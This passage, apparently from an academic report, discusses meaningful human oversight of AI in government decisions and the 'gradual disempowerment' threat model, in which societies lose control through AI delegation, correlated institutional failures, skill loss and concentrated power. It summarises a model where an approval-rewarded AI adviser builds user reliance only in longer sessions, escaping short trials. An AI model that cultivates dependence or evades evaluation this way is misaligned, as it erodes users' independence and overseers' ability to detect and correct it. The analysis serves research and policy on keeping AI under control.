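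When the rules apply, they should help officials form a judgement and refuse a recommendation, but they will not show whether an official used those abilities in a particular case. They also may not ensure the third condition of effective control. A supplier can provide a working override button, and the agency can train people to press it, even if nobody can still do the work once the system stops.

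### Green's objection to human oversight

After surveying 41 policies on government algorithms, Green argued that rules like these can do harm. They rely on people to notice and correct a system's mistakes, but experiments on reviewers suggest that people often cannot. The promise of human review then makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When it fails, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the result rather than on the supplier or the managers who chose the system. A rule against solely automated decisions can also encourage an agency to add a reviewer who contributes nothing.

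Butler describes a British scandal that fits part of this argument. In 2014 the Home Office asked an exam company to look for cheating in an English test taken by visa applicants. The company's voice-recognition algorithm flagged 97% of 58,000 results. Although the figure was implausibly high, the Home Office relied on the findings to withdraw thousands of student visas. Officials' legal power to reject the evidence did not protect the students.

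One reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. Sales argues that people value being heard by another person, and that officials can act as "safety-valves" when a rule treats an unusual case unfairly. A woman who missed a benefits deadline because her child was in hospital may need someone who can make an exception, even if the system applied the rules perfectly. But a reviewer who never reads her letter explaining this cannot judge whether she should get one either.

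Another reply is that weak oversight may be better than none. If an agency no longer had to keep a reviewer, it might automate the whole decision instead of fixing the system. That is a real risk, but Green would not simply abolish review. He would also require the agency to submit its case for the algorithm, and its evidence that the oversight works, to public scrutiny before it starts. Showing that caseworkers had caught 90% of planted errors would be good evidence, unlike their signatures alone.

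### A permit for a food van

Suppose a woman applies to an English council for a permit to sell food from a van outside a railway station. The council's AI system reads her application, recommends refusal because the van would block the pavement, and drafts the letter. Its summary does not mention her measured plan, which shows there would be enough room for pedestrians. An officer reads the summary, does not open the plan and signs the letter after 70 seconds. The officer has the authority to grant the permit. The council's guidance tells officers to follow the system except in unusual cases, and over the past year this officer granted 6 of the 200 permits the system recommended refusing.

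The applicant could argue that the officer acted under dictation or fettered her discretion. That argument would probably fail, because the guidance allows exceptions and the six permits suggest that the officer does not treat every recommendation as final. The result would be different if the officer's manager had emailed her to say there were to be no more exceptions that year. The applicant would have a better chance arguing that the officer failed to consider relevant evidence.

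She could also argue that there was no meaningful human involvement under the 2025 Act. The six earlier permits matter less here, because the question is what the officer contributed to this decision. The officer had the authority to change it, but spent 70 seconds on it and did not look at the document that answered the only objection. A court or regulator could well find that the officer's involvement was not meaningful.

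The two arguments also lead to different remedies. If a court found dictation, it would normally cancel the refusal and make the council decide again. Under the 2025 Act, the refusal would not be unlawful just because it was automated, but the applicant could demand that a person review it. That would help her only if the person opened the plan, because a second officer who read only the same summary would probably refuse her again.

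If the first officer had spent 20 minutes studying the summary, her involvement would look more meaningful, but she still would not have known about the plan. A court that judged her involvement by the time she spent could mistake careful reading of an incomplete summary for independent judgement.

The applicant's legal status also matters, because data protection law protects people but not companies. If she had applied through a limited company, the argument about meaningful involvement would probably not be available, even though the officer would have done the same thing. Many of the developers whose appeals reach the planning minister are companies, so they would have to rely on the older rules about dictation, closed minds and relevant evidence. In an EU country, the AI Act would not help either, even after 2027, unless such permits fell within one of its high-risk fields. Cuatrecasas'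 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of those fields, and selling food outside a station does not obviously fit any of them.

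## From hollow offices to a disempowered society

If a court finds that an officer never properly considered the food-van application, it can make the council decide again. This remedy works because the judges can study the file for themselves and the council will obey them. It would stop working if the judges, the councillors who supervise the officer and the voters who elect the councillors all depended on similar AI systems, because none of them could then correct the others.

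In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that a whole society could reach this point without anyone seizing power, through many small and apparently sensible uses of AI in the economy, culture and the state.

### Why states look after people

States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote. Kulveit and colleagues give at least as much weight to states' need for people to pay taxes, fight in armies and staff offices. If AI systems did most of this work, governments would have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content. Voting could then become less effective too, because citizens would have little left to withhold from a government that ignored the result.

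Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work and spending, and 20% from taxing AI companies. If a tenth of the population stopped working and spending for a year in protest, the government would lose about 8% of its revenue. If the shares were reversed, it would lose about 2% and could probably wait for the protest to end.

English history shows the same dependence from the ruler's side. Charles I governed without Parliament from 1629 until 1640, when he needed it to fund a war against the Scots. A government that lived on AI revenue would be in Charles's position in the 1630s, except that its income might never run short.

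David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account that eighteenth-century Prussia began educating ordinary people because armies with muskets needed trained soldiers. Duvenaud suggests that this process could reverse once armies no longer need ordinary people.

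There is broader evidence that rulers share power when they have something to fear. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a paper on why capitalism survives its crises, cites a study by Aidt and Jensen which found that, between 1820 and 1938, European countries extended the vote when the threat of revolution was higher. It also sets out a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that giving a crowd the vote is more credible than promising higher wages or cheaper bread, because the vote lasts and rulers may break a promise once the crowd has gone home.

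Much depends on whether the vote would still protect people if they could never again threaten to revolt. Elections also rest on courts, habits and the beliefs of politicians, none of which would vanish as soon as the government had no human clerks left. Duvenaud accepts this and expects support for democracy to fade gradually. But the theory gives some reason for his concern, since the threat of revolt can keep rulers in check even if no revolt happens, and nothing visible would change at first if that threat disappeared.

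### Oil states as a partial test

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil or gas. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence of what happens when a state needs its people less. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises a similar argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who call the danger the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the resource curse, the hypothesis that countries rich in natural resources tend to have less democracy, development and freedom.

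The comparison with rentier states is easy to overstate. Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly well off but have little say in government. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, wrongly groups them with Venezuela as rentier states where most citizens live in "abject poverty". Duvenaud describes Saudi Arabia more accurately, saying that many members of the extended royal family hold comfortable posts with little real work and can lose them if they cause trouble.

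Norway also became rich from oil but stayed democratic. It had been a democracy for decades before it found large reserves in 1969, which suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. Researchers disagree about how strong the general effect is. Michael Ross found that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments stay in power, whereas Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for resources to prevent democracy.

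Oil also removes only part of a state's dependence on its people. The Saudi government can manage without much income tax, but it still needs soldiers, police and civil servants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators have needed supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that loyal AI systems could take over those jobs. Duvenaud gives the example of a general who announces on the radio that he is now president. At present, officials can phone soldiers they know to find out whether the army is following him. If a few technicians controlled an army of robots, officials would have no soldiers to call to check his claim.

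Losing these supports could therefore have a larger effect than oil has had. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) cites a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which automation and repression reinforce each other. But no country has yet replaced most of its workers, soldiers and officials, so this part of the argument rests on theory.

### Competition, and people who are richer but matter less

Even a government that wanted people to stay influential might hand over decisions to AI because its rivals had done so. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on companies. If one firm approves loans in a second and another waits two days for a human reviewer, customers will probably choose the faster one. Duvenaud thinks it will eventually seem irresponsible to let a human surgeon operate when a machine is safer.

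It is unclear how far competition between countries would force them to neglect their citizens. Duvenaud mentions work by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that rivalry between states limits how much they can spend on welfare. Duvenaud also mentions a later model in which two rival powers both continue to spend heavily on it. The number of rivals and the size of the first-mover advantage may therefore matter a great deal.

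Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks though they may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people control how 90 of them are used. AI then raises output to 10,000 units, and people control 200 of them. They control more than twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 2%.

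Relative disempowerment can become absolute if something people need becomes scarce. If people's income doubles while the machine economy bids up the price of land and energy tenfold, they can afford only a fifth as much of either as before. Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period before such shortages. He fears that people will have lost their political influence by the time they need it to protect their homes and food supply.

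### When the institutions that could help fail together

In the constitutional cases, when one office lost control, another group of people still had it. The Commons could remove the ministers who governed in the monarch's name, and a court corrected the unlawful prorogation of 2019 within weeks. These cases show how one hollow office affects a constitution that otherwise works, but not what would happen if every office became hollow at once.

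Suppose a minister, a parliamentary committee, a court, an auditor and a newspaper could each notice that a planning summary has left out a flood warning. Each misses such omissions 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the same omission in about 1 case in 400. Now suppose they use similar AI systems, with a shared blind spot that makes all five miss the omission in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, each misses it 12.5% of the time, independently of the rest. Each still misses 30% of omissions overall, but all five now miss the same one in about 1 case in 5.

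An auditor who tested the five institutions one at a time would give them the same marks in both situations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that if essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may become correlated. Researchers have measured correlated errors between AI models, including models from different companies, but it is a prediction that legislatures, courts and voters will all come to depend on such models.

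Institutions could also all lose the same kind of expert. A department that regrets dismissing its planners can hire replacements from a neighbouring council within months. But if every council has dismissed its planners, universities have probably closed their planning courses too, and there may be nobody left to teach new planners, so replacing them could take a generation.

Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one part of society can cause losses in others. People who earn less can spend less on campaigns and newspapers, which weakens them politically and makes it harder for them to defend their income. AI systems that produce most of what people read could also influence whether people object to these losses.

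Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing would organise, strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to use the systems. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before the technology arrives, so a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

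The objection is partly persuasive. Duvenaud himself predicts that many unemployed people will become full-time activists, though he expects governments to respond by restricting protest. He recalls the Canadian lorry drivers who blocked the centre of Ottawa for about three weeks in 2022, and says that in future nobody will have a big lorry to park there. If both are right, the timing of the opposition matters, because a strike is much more powerful while the strikers still do work that others need.

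### When a loss becomes permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding test for permanent disempowerment. Humanity must lose both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. No amount of delegation meets the test if people can still replace the systems and revise the arrangement. But people living in comfort could still be permanently disempowered.

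Lost skills are one possible obstacle to recovery. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model a population whose ability grows with practice and shrinks as people delegate more work to AI. People delegate more when AI is better than they are, so a small loss of skill can lead to more delegation and a further loss. In the simulations, average human ability is 59% of its maximum when AI is 85% as good as an expert. It drops to 16% when AI reaches 90%, and to under 5% at 95%.

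These figures are predictions, and the evidence for them is thin. For four kinds of work, including the Polish colonoscopies, the researchers chose the rate of forgetting to match a single measured decline, so the match does not test the model. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, but many other things affect those scores. By their measure, GPT-4 had already reached 86% of expert ability in March 2023. If the model is right, occupations that rely heavily on AI should soon show a steep loss of skill that researchers could measure.

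The paper describes recovery from near-total dependence as extremely slow, but its learning equation suggests a less extreme delay for people who give up AI completely. Going from no ability to half of the maximum takes them a little over three times as long as going from half to 80%. This could still take many years, depending on how fast people learn. But few institutions could give up AI completely when none of their staff could do the work. Prevention looks much easier, since in the simulations doing a fifth of all tasks without AI left people with almost twice as much ability.

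Reliance can also grow because an adviser encourages it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who is always free to ignore an AI adviser. Let ε be the share of her behaviour that follows its advice. In the next round this share becomes

(1−δ)ε + η(1−ε),

where η measures how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and δ how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, a person who starts out fully independent follows the advice in 54% of her behaviour after ten rounds, and the share levels off at two thirds.

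Oberman measures the human's power by what she can still guarantee herself whatever the adviser says. This falls as ε rises, even if the adviser never misuses its influence. He also finds that an adviser rewarded for approval may have a reason to build reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one example, the adviser's best strategy never builds reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions. A department that tests a system for two weeks could therefore miss this behaviour.

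In this model, reliance fades once the adviser stops encouraging it. With δ at 0.05, it halves in about 14 rounds. But the person doesn't get back whatever the adviser steered away in the meantime. A minister who stopped relying on her system could recover her independence within a year, but the houses would still be on the flood plain. The model covers only one person and one adviser, so it applies to whole institutions only by analogy. It also leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own.

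Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, attempts a simulation at the level of institutions. In the simulation, governments repeatedly move money and experts to whatever crisis is attracting attention, until they can no longer plan ahead or challenge what AI systems recommend. Elections continue, and representatives ratify the recommendations. Without safeguards, human capacity falls below the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. When people have ways to contest decisions and rules direct attention to important problems, this still happens, but it takes 25 to 35 years.

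Those dates depend on the equations and threshold Sahoo chose, so they are not estimates of how long real governments have. His main remedy is sensible even if the dates are wrong. He would give institutions that work on long-term problems their own protected budgets and require people to deliberate over some important decisions themselves, accepting that this would be slower.

### Whether good advisers would prevent it

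In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that reliable AI advisers would warn people that they were losing control. He supposes that researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Presidents and company heads could then ask truthful advisers where current policies were leading, and tell those advisers to keep humans in charge. Because the loss of control is gradual, people could also wait until they understood it better before deciding how to respond.

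Duvenaud considers good AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons why it might not be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate to prevent it, as European governments did before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have AI advisers that are fully on their side, because such advisers could help organise anti-government protests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to hand over power to AI systems voluntarily, with each step making the next more attractive, even when the systems do what their users want.

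Davidson replies that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders should be able to agree on limits. He compares their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which also helps explain why constitutional conventions last. But a country would lose nothing by breaking the agreement if doing so gave it a lead so large that its rival could never retaliate. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest where leads are small and each side can see what the other is doing.

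He also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, which might be wiser and less selfish than people. Duvenaud agrees that in a good future AI would probably make most decisions, as long as people who examined how it ran things would approve. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. So the two sides disagree less about delegation than about whether people could still change course if they disapproved.

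Davidson expects that they could, because they would still own things. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to the people who own them, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Officials who hold formal power over the state would keep it. But ownership and office are forms of formal authority, which can outlast control. For example, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends them.

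Ownership also protects people less when they have no other source of income. Someone who loses her savings today can earn more by working. Duvenaud points out that if nobody could sell their labour, a person who lost her capital would have no way to start again. People would depend completely on the state to protect their property or pay them an income, and the state would no longer need them.

### Whether the Crown's decline is reassuring

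Duvenaud uses the British monarchy to show how an owner can lose control. He says the king once seemed to have all the power, but the important discussions and decisions gradually moved to Parliament and the press. He fears that humanity could become a "useless head of state" in an economy it nominally owns and doesn't understand.

Critics of the comparison point out that monarchs did not give up power as quietly as it suggests. Parliament defeated Charles I in war and had him tried and executed, James II fled an invasion, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later kings therefore had good reason to yield peacefully. If force was the main cause, the history resembles a violent AI takeover followed by surrenders more than it resembles a gradual loss of power. But William IV faced no threat of execution in 1835. The violence explains why the Crown became dependent on Parliament better than it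 explains the slow loss of its remaining powers.

A more important difference is that power passed to representatives whom people could choose and remove, which is why most people now welcome the Crown's decline. For the Crown itself, though, the loss was permanent. Duvenaud's comparison puts all of humanity in the Crown's position, so the subjects' success is no comfort.

In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett argues that the Industrial Revolution reduced aristocrats' relative power without necessarily making them worse off, and that most other people benefited. In his view, humans could likewise prosper in a growing economy that AI systems mostly controlled, and the AI systems' interests might count too. Duvenaud's impression is that the English aristocracy ended up slightly poorer. There are examples to support both views, since families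 who owned coal or land in central London did very well, while many who depended on farm rents had to sell their estates.

The survival of aristocrats and the monarch may also have depended on protections and opportunities that people could lose. Aristocrats kept the protection of the courts, and they could take jobs, join company boards or marry into industrial fortunes. An Act of Parliament now sets part of the British monarch's income as a share of the Crown Estate's profits. In 2023 the government announced that it would cut that share from 25% to 12%, because offshore wind farms were about to increase the profits. The cut did not make the King poor, but other people decided how much he would receive.

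The Crown's decline is therefore good evidence that people can lose control and stay comfortable, but much weaker evidence that the comfort would last. The people who took over needed public support and lived under the same laws as the aristocrats they replaced.

### Machines in control, or the people who direct them

Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment end with a small number of people in charge. Citizens would lose influence, but he sees no reason why the heads of leading governments and companies would too, unless the AI systems were misaligned. He guesses that a world in which alignment succeeds and everyone still loses control is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The estimate comes from what he calls rough notes, but it is a useful challenge to the claim that *all* humans would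 lose control.

Duvenaud considers the difference less important than whether the state needs its citizens, and says he would be very frightened of a human dictator who didn't need them. Most people would have no say under either outcome. But citizens can try to persuade, divide or outlive a ruling group, whereas nobody could bargain with systems that no longer responded to anyone.

The tests for a single office can help to tell the two apart if researchers apply them to the people at the top.

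| Event | If a few people direct the systems | If nobody effectively does |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders change their priorities | Decisions change across many institutions | The wording changes but most decisions do not |
| New leaders replace them | Policy follows the new leaders' wishes | Policy continues much as before |
| The leaders order a major system to stop | It stops, and they can govern without it | They have to restart it because essential services fail |
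| The leaders want to spend the profits differently | The money goes where they choose | The systems go on reinvesting it as before |

No single row would be conclusive. New leaders may continue old policies because they agree with them, and a system may have shaped the priorities that its users believe are their own. A president might also be able to redirect every system in the country but never dare to, because a rival country would overtake their own. The president would be in the same position as the transport minister who feared the prime minister's tally.

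### What researchers could measure

Most of the evidence so far concerns individuals or single offices. Researchers have measured how often people accept wrong advice, how some skills decline, and how often different AI models make the same mistakes. *Who's in Charge?* measures signs of disempowerment in conversations with a chatbot, but treats the loss described by Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural. Adding up the conversations would not show whether a parliament could still overrule an AI recommendation.

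*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that the field still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. It suggests following institutions over time to detect disempowerment before the worst effects appear. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts some changes that such a study might find. Machines would originate a growing share of decisions, people would make substantive interventions less often, and those who approve decisions would increasingly do so without working out the reasons for them. It also predicts that work and trust would concentrate on a few efficient AI systems.

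These signs would not distinguish useful delegation from a loss of control, since the first three would also appear if people sensibly handed routine work to a reliable system. As a better test, an auditor could plant the same omission in files that go to a ministry, a parliamentary committee and a court, and count how often all three miss it. If each misses 30% of omissions and their mistakes are independent, all three should miss the same one about 3% of the time. A figure near 20% would show that they could not reliably correct each other.

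The auditor could then withdraw the shared AI systems from all three for the same week. If the court still decided its cases, it could help repair the ministry. If all three came to a halt, they would all need to hire experts at once, and the auditor could find out how many the country still had.
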